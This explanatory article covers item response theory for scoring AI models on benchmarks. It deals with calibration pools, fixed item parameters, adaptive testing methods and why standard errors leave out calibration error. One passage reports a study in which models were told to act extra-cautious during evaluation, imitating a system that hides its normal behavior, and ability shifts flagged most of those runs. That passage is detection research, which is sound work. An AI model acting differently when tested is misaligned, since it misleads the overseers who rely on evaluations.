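# Fixing item parameters from a calibration set and scoring new models: does two-step IRT estimation suit AI benchmark evaluation?

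## How benchmark items are calibrated and new models scored

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for test results. It places each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability on the same scale and uses the two to model the chance of a right answer. Statisticians and psychologists, among them Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and Allan Birnbaum, developed it in the 1950s and 1960s for tests taken by people. Researchers now also apply it to AI benchmarks, the sets of questions or tasks used to compare AI models.

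Many of these applications run in two stages. An evaluator first estimates the properties of the questions from the answers of a pool of existing models, then treats those estimates as known when scoring a new model. This takes little computation and keeps old and new scores on one scale. But the estimates are uncertain, often based on no more than one or two hundred models, and the new model may not resemble the pool. A standard error that ignores these problems will tend to be too small. How much too small, and whether another procedure would do better, depends on how both stages work.

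### From a table of answers to a probability

Calibration starts with a table that the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls the response matrix. It has one row per model and one column per item, and each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. An item can be a multiple-choice question, a programming problem or a long task for an agent. For agents, a row stands for a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that handles tool use and error recovery, so the measured ability belongs partly to the scaffold. The tables tend to have more columns than rows. Truong and Koyejo list 48 models by 12,257 questions for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and 134 systems by 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues.

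A row is usually summarized by its mean, which is the model's accuracy. Models' accuracies often cover different questions, because not every model answers every item. LiveCodeBench, for example, draws on programming contests and keeps adding problems. Its table has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but about 11% of the cells are empty because evaluators ran older models on 713 or 880 problems and newer ones on the full set. If an old model scores 60% and a new one 55%, the new one could still be stronger if the extra problems were hard enough.

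IRT separates the two influences. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each item has a difficulty b, each AI model has an unobserved ability θ, and the probability of a right answer depends only on the difference θ − b. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When θ = b, the probability of success is one half, whatever the discrimination a. The discrimination sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. With a = 1, an AI model one unit below the item's difficulty succeeds 27% of the time, and one that is one unit above succeeds 73% of the time. With a = 2, the figures are 12% and 88%. Setting a = 1 for all items gives the Rasch model. The letter ξ stands for all of an item's parameters.

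Suppose an AI model has ability 0.5 and all items have a = 1. Its expected accuracy is 72% on two items with difficulties −1 and 0, but 28% on two items with difficulties 1 and 2. An evaluator who knows the difficulties can estimate the model's ability from either pair. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that one reason to prefer IRT abilities to raw pass rates is that the estimates stay on a common scale when models answer different subsets of items.

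*Models*, a chapter in the 2026 edition of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, proves that under the Rasch model the number of right answers on a given set of items holds all the information in the data about θ, so scoring by accuracy loses nothing. Under the 2PL, each right answer has to be weighted in proportion to its item's discrimination. Real benchmarks seem to call for the 2PL. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, and found that discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Adding parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips brought almost no improvement.

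Both versions assume that one ability per model accounts for all systematic differences between models on these items. An AI model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding violates this assumption on any benchmark that mixes the two. Both versions also assume local independence, which means that once θ is given, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another, so the probability of a whole row is the product of the item probabilities. Items that share a reading passage or a prompt template can violate local independence.

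Such violations do occur. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) examines systematic differences in which items suit which models. Its method, a latent space item response model, places models and items in a shared space and raises the probability of a correct answer the closer a model lies to an item. Across eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities and three factors explained 77%. The common response is to fit a separate scale to each benchmark. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* after a single scale for six benchmarks and multidimensional models both gave worse results. Separate scales reduce the problem, but a single benchmark may still measure more than one ability.

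### A scale without a natural zero

The formula for P depends on ability and difficulty only through the product a(θ − b), so it does not fix the scale. For any positive number u and any number v, replacing θ with uθ + v, b with ub + v and a with a/u leaves every probability unchanged. No amount of data can therefore distinguish the old values from the new ones. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (van der Linden and Barrett, 2015) explains that this is why IRT parameters need a convention before anyone can estimate them.

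Analysts usually set the mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 in the calibration pool, the n models whose answers are used to estimate the item parameters. Abilities are therefore relative to this pool, and an ability of 1 means one standard deviation above its average.

The convention defines the scale relative to the pool of models used for calibration. Suppose an evaluator calibrates a benchmark on models from 2024, then later calibrates the same items from scratch on models from 2026, which average 1.5 on the first scale with the same spread as the 2024 models. The second calibration resets that average to 0, so an item with difficulty 1 on the first scale has difficulty −0.5 on the second, even though the item is unchanged. As van der Linden and Barrett stress, parameters from separate calibrations are comparable only through a linking function that maps one set onto the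 other. An evaluator who keeps the 2024 item parameters and uses them to score the 2026 models needs no such function, because the new abilities are on the old scale.

### Calibrating the items

Calibration means estimating a and b for every item from the pool models' answers. This is harder because the models' abilities are also unknown.

Joint maximum likelihood estimates all abilities and item parameters together by choosing the values that make the observed table most probable. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a teaching module on the method, explains that each additional test taker adds another unknown ability, so the item estimates stay biased however large the sample grows. The bias shrinks as the number of items J rises, and Truong and Koyejo regard it as small for benchmarks with more than about 100 items.

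Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the flaw by averaging over the abilities instead of estimating them. The analyst assumes that abilities in the pool follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which also settles the scale. For each model i in the pool, the probability of its row of answers is then an average over all possible abilities, weighted by the normal density φ. The analyst looks for the item parameters that maximise the product of these averages:

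L(ξ) = ∏ᵢ ∫ [ ∏ⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | θ, ξⱼ) ] φ(θ) dθ

Here yᵢⱼ is the 0 or 1 in the cell for model i and item j. The integral has no closed form, so software replaces it with a sum over a grid of ability values and fits the item parameters with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. Starting from provisional item parameters, the program calculates how probable each grid value is for each model, given that model's answers. It then adjusts the item parameters. In the Rasch case, it changes each item's difficulty until the expected number of right answers under those probabilities equals the number the pool gave. It repeats both steps until the values stop changing. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next.

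With few models, an item may happen to split the pool perfectly, so that every abler model passes and every weaker one fails. A steeper curve then always fits better, and the estimate of the item's discrimination, a, grows without limit. The difficulty estimate can do the same for an item that nearly all models pass or nearly all fail. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues restrain both estimates by adding priors, distributions that penalize extreme values. To test the priors, they split their models into random halves, calibrated on each half separately, took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half, and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Without priors, 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. With priors, 68% and 76% remained, so roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent discrimination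 still came from the particular models in the pool.

Bayesian calibration puts priors on both abilities and item parameters and estimates a joint probability distribution over them. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) software draws thousands of samples from that distribution. Each sample is a complete set of plausible abilities and item parameters, so the spread of an item's difficulty across samples shows how precisely the calibration data determine it. Hofmann and colleagues used this method to calibrate items on 102 language models from a public leaderboard. However, they treated each item's parameters as fixed when scoring, so the scoring doesn't account for uncertainty in those parameters.

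### Scoring a new model

With item parameters in hand, the new model's ability is the only unknown left. The evaluator runs the model on some or all of the J items and looks for the θ that best accounts for the answers. Under maximum likelihood, that is the θ which satisfies

∑ⱼ aⱼ (yⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)) = 0

The equation sets the weighted number of right answers equal to the number expected at that ability. It has no finite solution if the model gets everything right or everything wrong, because a higher (or lower) θ always fits better. This sometimes happens on short tests, or on benchmarks where strong models answer almost every item correctly.

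A prior for θ, normally the same standard normal distribution as in the calibration, keeps the estimate finite. The evaluator can then report the peak of the posterior distribution (the posterior mode, or MAP estimate) or its average (the posterior mean, or EAP estimate). Both Hofmann and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the mode. The prior also pulls estimates towards the pool's average, most strongly when the answers provide little information. Lim and Kang (2024), in *The irtQ R package*, a guide to software for human testing, score simulated test takers on 30 questions with and without a prior. One test taker receives −1.35 by maximum likelihood (standard error 0.39) and −1.29 as a posterior mean (standard error 0.33). On a benchmark with thousands of items, the difference will rarely matter.

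The precision of a score depends on the items behind it. For the 2PL, the Fisher information at ability θ is

I(θ) = ∑ⱼ aⱼ² Pⱼ(θ)(1 − Pⱼ(θ))

and the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately 1/√I(θ). An item contributes most when its difficulty equals the ability, where P is one half and the contribution is a²/4. Items that a model is nearly certain to pass or to fail contribute almost nothing. Adaptive testing exploits this by choosing, after each answer, the unused item with the highest information at the current estimate. Hofmann and colleagues apply the idea to language models during training: on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the most informative items are very easy ones early in a simulated training run and very hard ones at the end.

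In a small example, four items all have a = 1, with difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2. A new model answers the first two correctly and misses the others. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ at which the four probabilities of a correct answer add up to 2. That θ is 0.5, because the difficulties are symmetric around 0.5.

| Difficulty b | Answer | P at θ = 0.5 | Information P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
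| −1 | right | 0.818 | 0.149 |
| 0 | right | 0.622 | 0.235 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.378 | 0.235 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.182 | 0.149 |

The information from the four items adds up to about 0.77, so the standard error is 1/√0.77, or about 1.14. A rough 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 2.7, which covers most of any plausible pool, so four items give a very imprecise estimate. A fifth item with difficulty 5 would add only about 0.01 to the information. Since no item with a = 1 can contribute more than 0.25, a standard error of 0.1 requires at least 400 such items.

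With a standard normal prior, the posterior mode for the same answers is about 0.22 and its standard error about 0.75. The apparent gain in precision comes from assuming that the new model belongs to the same population as the pool.

The value 1.14 is a conditional standard error, which describes how much the estimate would vary over repeated answers if the true difficulties were −1, 0, 1 and 2. In practice these difficulties are estimates from the calibration, and the formula leaves out the calibration error, the difference between the estimated and true difficulties. If the calibration had placed all four items 0.3 too high, the estimate would be 0.8 instead of 0.5, but the standard error would still be 1.14.

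### Three meanings of "two-step"

Papers in this literature use "two-step" for quite different procedures. One is the sequence just described, calibrating items on a pool and then scoring new models with the item parameters held at their calibrated values. The second stage, fixed-parameter scoring, is routine in human testing. Adaptive licensing exams score candidates against a bank of previously calibrated questions, and testing organisations also calibrate new questions against the old ones. Lim and Kang demonstrate this by fixing the parameters of 50 established questions while estimating those of 10 new ones, which puts the new questions on the existing scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies the same approach to language models, letting evaluators link newly generated items to a Rasch-calibrated set of anchor items.

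Another procedure has a different target. Kuha and Bakk (2023), in *Two-step estimation of latent trait models*, are concerned with structural parameters β, which describe how abilities are distributed or how they relate to other variables. For AI models, β might be the average ability of open-weight models or the yearly trend in ability. Step one estimates the item parameters from the answers alone. Step two holds them at those estimates, written ξ̃, and finds the β that maximises

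∑ᵢ log ∫ [ ∏ⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | θ, ξ̃ⱼ) ] p(θ | xᵢ, β) dθ

where xᵢ is the observed variable, such as a release date. The integral has the same form as in marginal calibration, but the items are now constants and the distribution of ability is the unknown. To leave that distribution free, Kuha and Bakk fix the scale through the parameters of one item instead of through the pool's mean and standard deviation.

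The two-step method estimates β without scoring individual models. Scoring every model first and then fitting a trend line to the scores would be what Kuha and Bakk call three-step estimation, which in its naive form is biased by measurement error in the scores. In two-step estimation, the steps can use different data if the items behave the same way in both datasets, and the analyst can widen the standard error of β to reflect the uncertainty from step one.

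The remaining use of "two-step" refers to an algorithm. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018), which applies IRT to game-playing programs, describes Birnbaum's method as an "iterative two-step procedure". The method starts with rough abilities, such as the number of right answers, and estimates the item parameters as though those abilities were correct. It then re-estimates the abilities as though the item parameters were correct, and alternates between the two steps until it meets a stopping rule. Both steps use the same table of answers and keep revising their estimates, and the method carries nothing over from an old pool to a new model.

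Below, "two-step estimation" means that item parameters are estimated in a first step and held fixed in the second. This includes fixed-parameter scoring, where the second step estimates one new model's ability, and Kuha and Bakk's "two-step estimator", where the second step estimates β. Birnbaum's alternation is instead classed with joint or one-step estimation, because it uses all the data to estimate both item parameters and abilities.

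## The case for fixing item parameters and scoring new models against them

New AI models appear every few weeks, and evaluators want to compare each one with the models they have already tested. If they recalibrate the items each time, the scale changes with the pool of models, and an old model's published ability estimate changes even though nobody has rerun the model. Fixing the item parameters prevents this, because a new model's answers then affect only its own score.

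Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, make this argument for benchmark suites that gain datasets over time. For each new dataset, a set of reference models answers the questions, and the analyst estimates parameters for the new items while holding those of earlier "anchor" items at their old values. The alternative, concurrent calibration, re-estimates everything each time a dataset is added, which takes more work as the suite grows.

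Fixing the anchors' parameters gave almost the same accuracy as concurrent calibration. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking from which the study used 395 models and six datasets, 100 anchor items per dataset predicted full accuracy to within two or three percentage points on average. The predicted ranking correlated with the full ranking at 0.94 under both fixed and concurrent calibration, against 0.91 for plain accuracy on 100 random questions. With 25 questions, the correlations were 0.88 for fixed calibration, 0.89 for concurrent calibration and 0.82 for plain accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 57 subjects, random questions recovered the ranking as well as either IRT method when there were 25 or more per subject, but they predicted accuracy less well, especially when few questions were used.

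A fixed scale also lets an outside auditor score a new model from its answers and a published list of item difficulties and discriminations, without the original response table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one such use. To imitate a system that hides its normal behavior, they instructed models to behave with maximum caution during an evaluation, then compared each model's estimated ability on 40 items with its earlier estimate. When the instruction applied to every item, the estimate rose by a median of 1.69, and this comparison flagged 84% of the runs. If someone had recalibrated the items between the two tests, a change in the scale could have caused part of any such shift.

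### Comparing models that answered different questions

Evaluators often can't give every model the same questions. Hospitals can't share patient data, for example, and security testers make their attacks harder or easier depending on how a model responds. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives both cases as reasons to prefer Rasch abilities to average scores.

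To test this, they drew 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions from each dataset and scored, on every subset, a model that they had left out of the calibration. The range of Rasch estimates included the ability estimated from the full dataset. The average score, converted to the same scale, was often far from that ability.

In another experiment, they scored a model on 50 questions and used the result to predict which of 50 other questions it would answer correctly. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. The Rasch method reached 0.78 and the average score 0.50. The average score assigns the same probability to every question, so it can't rank them and its AUC has to be 0.50. The gain came from knowing the questions' difficulties, and doesn't show that the Rasch ability estimate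 was better.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, which introduces a system called ATLAS. They split each benchmark's items into random halves and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test, the two rankings correlated at 0.943 for accuracy and 0.981 for ability. On HellaSwag, the correlation was only 0.002 higher for ability than for accuracy. The difference was much larger between related tests, with rankings on college and high-school chemistry correlating at 0.439 for accuracy and 0.904 for ability.

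Ability estimates can also distinguish models with the same accuracy. In one of their examples, two models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first had answered more of the hard items correctly. The Rasch model would have given them the same ability, since they answered the same items and got the same number right. The whole gap therefore comes from the estimated discriminations and guessing rates, and is only as reliable as they are.

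### tinyBenchmarks and metabench

The current methods were first developed to make evaluation less expensive. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, cite an estimate that one run of HELM, a large suite of language tasks, takes more than 4,000 GPU hours or over $10,000 in fees. Answers from hundreds of earlier models were already public, and *tinyBenchmarks* used them to find 100 items per dataset that could represent the rest.

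Their IRT model is a two-parameter model in which each AI model has several abilities instead of one. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that predicted best. The fit yields a probability distribution for every item parameter, but they keep only its mean. They then group items with similar parameters into clusters and take the most central item of each as an anchor. A new model answers the anchors, and the analyst finds its abilities by maximum likelihood with the item parameters fixed, which amounts to an ordinary logistic regression. The last step fills in the items that the model never saw:

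estimated accuracy = (right answers on the items given + sum of predicted probabilities on the other items) / J

A poor IRT model would bias this figure, so they average it with a weighted score on the anchors. To decide how much weight the IRT prediction gets, they estimate the IRT model's bias by calibrating on some of the training models and checking predictions for the others. They treat the variance of the IRT prediction as zero in this calculation. Calibration error therefore partly affects the weight, but they do not give the result a margin of error that accounts for it.

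With three quarters of the 395 leaderboard models used for calibration, predictions from 100 items per dataset were off by about two percentage points on average. On MMLU, the predictions used 100 questions instead of 14,000, and the error stayed within four points for all but one of 99 test models. Maia Polo and colleagues also prove, assuming the true item parameters are known, that their estimate converges to the best possible prediction as the number of administered items grows.

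metabench, which Alex Kipnis and colleagues published in 2025, has the same aim but filters items by the information they carry and searches repeatedly for a small, stable subset. Both methods give every model the same short list of items.

Li and colleagues later used the released code of both projects to check how well their IRT models fit. They measured fit with the RMSEA, which expresses the gap between the observed answers and those the model implies. Values below 0.05 count as good and values above 0.10 as poor. For metabench, the RMSEA ranged from 0.04 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 0.14 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For tinyBenchmarks, it ranged from 364 to 647.

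Li and colleagues attribute the poor fit to estimating up to 15 abilities from only 395 models. With 15 abilities, each item has 16 parameters, which must be estimated from at most 395 right or wrong answers. But by the usual formula, an RMSEA of 364 with 395 models requires a misfit statistic about 50 million times its expected value, which looks more like a numerical breakdown than ordinary misfit. Either way, the item parameters are hard to interpret as measurements. Yet they predicted benchmark accuracy to within two points, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that a calibration is sound.

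### Fluid Benchmarking step by step

Hofmann and colleagues replaced the fixed list with items chosen for each model. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate 2PL to each of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, using the answers of 102 language models. The pool contains only pretrained models, because fine-tuned or merged versions form clusters of near-copies that could distort the fit.
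2. Keep one value of a and one of b for each item and treat them as fixed.
3. Give the new model an item, and estimate its ability as the posterior mode.
4. Give it the unused item with the highest Fisher information at that estimate, update the estimate, and repeat until the item budget runs out.

Hofmann and colleagues tested it on six models: Amber-6.7B, OLMo1-7B, OLMo2-7B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and K2-65B. For each model, they used 61 to 94 published checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training. None of the six models or their relatives was in the calibration pool. A fixed scale suits training because a developer wants to add a point to the curve every few days without changing the earlier ones.

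They test validity by checking whether a score on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another benchmark for the same skill. They pair ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, with MMLU, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande, and measure the average distance between the predicted and actual ranks. For variance, they add up all the upward and downward movements of the training curve and divide by the net change from the first checkpoint to the last. Apart from a small correction for the number of checkpoints, a steady climb scores 1 and a jagged curve scores above 1.

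| Items | Measure (lower is better) | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rank distance | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | Total variation | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Rank distance | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 100 | Total variation | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Rank distance | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 500 | Total variation | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

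The middle column shows that most of the gain in validity comes from replacing accuracy with ability, while most of the gain in stability comes from item selection. Without item selection, IRT can make curves rougher. On HellaSwag with 100 random items, it raised total variation from 3.8 to 12.0.

Fluid Benchmarking is slightly more valid than the earlier methods, and its scores vary much less. At equal numbers of items, its rank distance was 8.7 against 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks, and 8.6 against 8.7 for metabench. Its total variation was 6.1 against 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks, and 5.5 against 17.9 for metabench. With 500 items, it also beat accuracy on the complete benchmarks, with a rank distance of 8.3 against 9.1 and total variation of 4.9 against 23.8. This may be partly because it avoids bad questions. A random sample of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with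 0.01 for a Fluid Benchmarking sample.

These are strong results for the scores, but they are weak evidence about calibration error. A calibration that placed every item too high would raise every checkpoint's score by about the same amount and leave the curve just as smooth.

Error in the item parameters matters more when the evaluator relies on the standard error of the ability estimate. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues stop a test once this standard error falls below the average gap between neighboring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in the training of OLMo1-7B and over 80 midway. The standard error leaves out uncertainty in the item parameters, so the test may stop before reaching the intended precision.

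Hofmann and colleagues also advise regularly updating the IRT model with data from newer language models, as do Maia Polo and colleagues. These updates limit how stable the scale can be, because each time the model is refitted from scratch, the old scores need to be linked to the new scale.

### Larger pools, predicted difficulties and continuous scores

ATLAS works much like Fluid Benchmarking but calibrates on far more models, between 3,467 and 4,680 per benchmark. It uses a three-parameter model, which adds a floor c for the chance that a weak model guesses correctly:

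P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Fitting thousands of items at once would take too long, so Li and colleagues calibrate them in subsets of at least 100. Each subset produces its own scale, but because all the models answered all the items, the researchers can put the subsets on a common scale by matching the mean and spread across them. To score a new model, ATLAS repeatedly picks an item at random from the five most informative unused ones and updates the posterior mean. It stops when the standard error falls to a chosen threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

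Li and colleagues judge a short test by how far its ability estimate is from the estimate based on all items. With a threshold of 0.1, ATLAS had a mean absolute error of 0.157 on HellaSwag after 41 items on average. The error was 0.240 with 100 random items, 0.198 with the tinyBenchmarks list and 0.514 with metabench's main list. On TruthfulQA, ATLAS had an error of 0.064 with 48 items. On WinoGrande, it needed 70 items for an error of 0.155, about the same as metabench's error with 133.

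These figures also allow a rough check of the standard errors. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean absolute size should be about 0.08. TruthfulQA meets this, but the error on HellaSwag and WinoGrande was almost twice that. HellaSwag tests averaged 41 items, so few can have reached the 500-item limit before meeting the threshold. A few outliers may explain part of the excess, as may using one estimator for the short test and another for the full set.

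The estimated discriminations may also be too high. To reach a standard error of 0.1 with 41 items, the items must contribute an average of about 2.4 each to the information, which requires discriminations above 3. Selecting items with such high estimates tends to favor those whose discrimination the calibration overestimated.

Truong and colleagues address a different problem, the work of calibrating new questions. Normally, many models must answer a new question before anyone can use it. Their "amortized" calibration instead predicts the question's difficulty from its text. A language model converts the question into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula, fitted to 172 models' answers on 22 datasets, computes its difficulty from that list. This fitted the data about as well as conventional calibration.

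The study uses the Rasch model because more complex IRT models predicted no better, probably because there were too few AI models in the data. It then scores new AI models by maximum likelihood with the difficulties fixed. This leaves out another source of error, because the difficulty of a new question is predicted but the scoring step treats it as known.

To measure efficiency, they simulated 200 test takers and counted how many questions a test needed to reach a reliability of 95%. Reliability here is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared standard error to the variance of the estimated abilities. Adaptive selection needed 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and up to 86% fewer. But the standard errors come from the information formula alone, so the calculation doesn't account for errors in the question difficulties.

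*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing to tasks such as summarization and translation, where answers receive a score between 0 and 1. It keeps the Rasch model's logistic curve for the expected score μ and assumes normal errors with variance kμ(1 − μ), where a single noise parameter k applies to the whole dataset. An item's difficulty follows from its average score in the calibration data. These data have 68 rows but come from only 17 models, each run at four temperatures (settings for the randomness of the output), and runs of the same model are hardly independent test takers.

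The goal is a ranking, so the method keeps testing until it can order each pair of neighboring models with enough confidence or exhausts its budget. The confidence that model 1 is better than model 2 is

Φ( (θ̂₁ − θ̂₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Both standard errors depend on test information alone.

With 2% of the items, the rankings agreed with those from full evaluation at a Kendall correlation of 0.75, against 0.62 for the same number of random items. Where the stated confidence in a pair's order was at least 95%, the order was right 99% of the time. This is the most direct support so far for the reported uncertainty, but the test was lenient. Many of the confident pairs were far apart, with a stated confidence well above 95%, and the method classed 51% of all pairs as ties, against 26% under full evaluation. Balkır and colleagues also leave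 out part of the information in each answer, which makes their standard errors somewhat too large and may partly offset the omission of calibration error.

They estimate that the initial calibration pays for itself only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. This hardly matters for public leaderboards, where models' answers already exist, but an organization that uses a private benchmark on a few models a year might never recoup the cost.

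### Short versions of safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well short tests reproduce full scores on their eight safety benchmarks. They randomly split the models 20 times, using 75% for calibration and 25% for testing. In each split, they used only the calibration models to fit the 2PL, select the items, and fit a flexible regression curve that predicts a model's full score from its short-test score and ability. They then applied this curve to the test models. They used the same regression for random item sets, so the difference between the selected and random sets reflects only the choice of items.

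Three fixed 25-item tests targeted the three factors behind the eight benchmarks. The error below is the root mean squared error (RMSE) on a score from 0 to 1.

| Target | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

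Adaptive tests were more efficient still. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones and recovered the ranking at 0.92 to 0.94. The first two benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and the third tests whether they refuse harmless ones.

The advantage shrinks as the test gets longer. By 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For a composite of all eight, 25 adaptive items did about as well as 55 random ones. The case for calibrated items is therefore strongest when each answer is expensive, as with long agent tasks or human graders, and weak when an evaluator can ask a few hundred questions.

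### Why accurate predictions do not validate the intervals

The methods differ in how they calibrate and score, but none of them adds calibration error to the uncertainty of an individual model's score.

| Source | Calibration | Scoring | Reported uncertainty | Calibration error included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia Polo and colleagues | 2PL with several abilities; three quarters of 395 models | Maximum likelihood | Average error over test models | No |
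| Hofmann and colleagues | 2PL; 102 models | Posterior mode | Standard error from test information | No |
| Li and colleagues | Three-parameter model; 3,467–4,680 models | Posterior mean | Standard error from test information | No |
| Truong and colleagues | Rasch, difficulty predicted from text; 172 models | Maximum likelihood | Reliability from test information | No |
| Balkır and colleagues | Rasch-type curve for continuous scores; 17 models at four temperatures | Bayesian updating | Standard errors and pairwise confidence from test information | No |
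| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 2PL with priors; three quarters of up to 192 models | Posterior mode | Intervals for the average error over 20 splits | Only for the average |

The last row is a partial exception because each split has its own calibration, so the differences between splits reflect some of the calibration error. But the resulting intervals describe how well the method does on average, not how far one model's score may be off.

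If short tests reproduce the full scores of models that played no part in the calibration, a defender of fixed parameters can reasonably argue that errors in the item parameters do little harm to the scores. Accurate predictions don't show that the intervals are the right width, though, because prediction error and interval width are separate quantities. Take the RMSE of 0.047 for refusal strictness and suppose that the errors are roughly normal. If an evaluator reports a standard error of 0.047 with each score, the 95% intervals will contain the true score about 95% of the time. If the reported standard error is 0.024, they will contain it only about 68% of the time, even though the scores and their RMSE are the same.

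The choice of target can also hide calibration error. Li and colleagues compare short-test abilities with full-test abilities, but calculate both from the same item parameters. If all the difficulties were 0.3 too high, both abilities would be about 0.3 too high and would still agree. Predicted accuracy wouldn't reveal the error either, because it depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

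An error that affects all items equally cancels out when evaluators only compare models on the same scale. In adaptive tests, however, strong models answer hard items and weak models answer easy ones. If the calibration placed the hard items 0.3 too high and the easy ones correctly, the gap between a strong and a weak model would be about 0.3 too wide, and neither model's standard error would reflect it. Ability estimates from the full test would share most of this error, because hard items also provide most of the information about a strong model there.

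Finally, an average over test models can hide large errors for a few of them, and a random split draws the test models from the same population as the calibration pool, while a newly released model may come from a different one. The direct check is to measure coverage, which is how often the interval for an individual model's ability contains the true value. Because true abilities are unknown in real data, the analyst must simulate responses using chosen abilities and item parameters, and repeat the calibration with a fresh pool each time.

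## The case for two-step estimation with a corrected variance

Kuha and Bakk ran simulations of this kind for their two-step estimator, but they checked intervals for the structural parameters β, not for one test taker's ability. Their method fixes the item parameters, so the scale stays stable and estimation takes little computation, but it includes the calibration error in the standard error of β.

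### The estimator and where it comes from

Step 1 estimates the item parameters, and step 2 holds them at those estimates, ξ̃. Kuha and Bakk set the scale by giving one item a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, so step 1 also estimates the mean and variance of ability, which they discard. Step 2 maximises the log-likelihood of the full model, ℓ(ξ̃, β), over β alone, whereas joint estimation maximises the same function over ξ and β together.

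Statisticians call this kind of two-step estimation pseudo-maximum likelihood. Gong and Samaniego (1981), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, define it for a model with two parameters. The analyst estimates one by some method other than full maximum likelihood, treats that estimate as the true value, and solves the likelihood equation for the other. They give conditions under which the result is consistent (it approaches the true value as the data grow) and approximately normal in large samples. They recommend the method when the likelihood is badly behaved over many parameters but well-behaved over a few. IRT is a natural candidate, since a 2PL for 500 items has 1,000 item parameters while a trend over time needs only two or three structural ones. Parke (1986), in a note also titled *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, found a simpler expression for the variance.

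Psychologists reached the same procedure by another route. In a 2019 forum post, Yves Rosseel described his version as "an old idea" that goes back to papers by Burt from 1973 and 1976. Rosseel and Loh published it in 2022 as "structural-after-measurement" estimation, for models with continuous latent variables and indicators. Its "local" form summarizes step 1 by the means and covariances of the latent variables. That doesn't work for items scored right or wrong, so Kuha and Bakk follow the "global" form, which fixes the item parameters in the likelihood. Bakk and Kuha (2017), in *Two-step estimation of models between latent classes and external variables*, had already derived standard errors that account for both steps when the latent variables have a few categories.

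When an analyst estimates everything at once, the variables in the structural model help determine the item parameters, so adding a covariate changes the meaning of the ability it is supposed to explain. Burt called this interpretational confounding. Kuha and Bakk show a mild case with survey data from 1,374 Dutch respondents on what people value in a job. Under joint estimation, the discrimination of the item "a responsible job" was 0.589 when gender was the only covariate and 0.804 when they added age, family, education and work, even though the survey answers were the same. The two-step estimate was 0.563 regardless of the covariates, because step 1 doesn't use them.

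On an AI benchmark, the same thing could happen when someone adds release date or training compute to a joint model. But Kuha and Bakk treat the problem as minor for continuous abilities, because the scale tends to shift only slightly, whereas discrete categories can change in character.

Their stronger practical argument is that the two-step method takes less computing time. In a second analysis, with 36 countries and 836 parameters, joint estimation took 4.5 hours from a single starting point. The two-step method took a little over half an hour in total, with many starting points.

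### What has to be true

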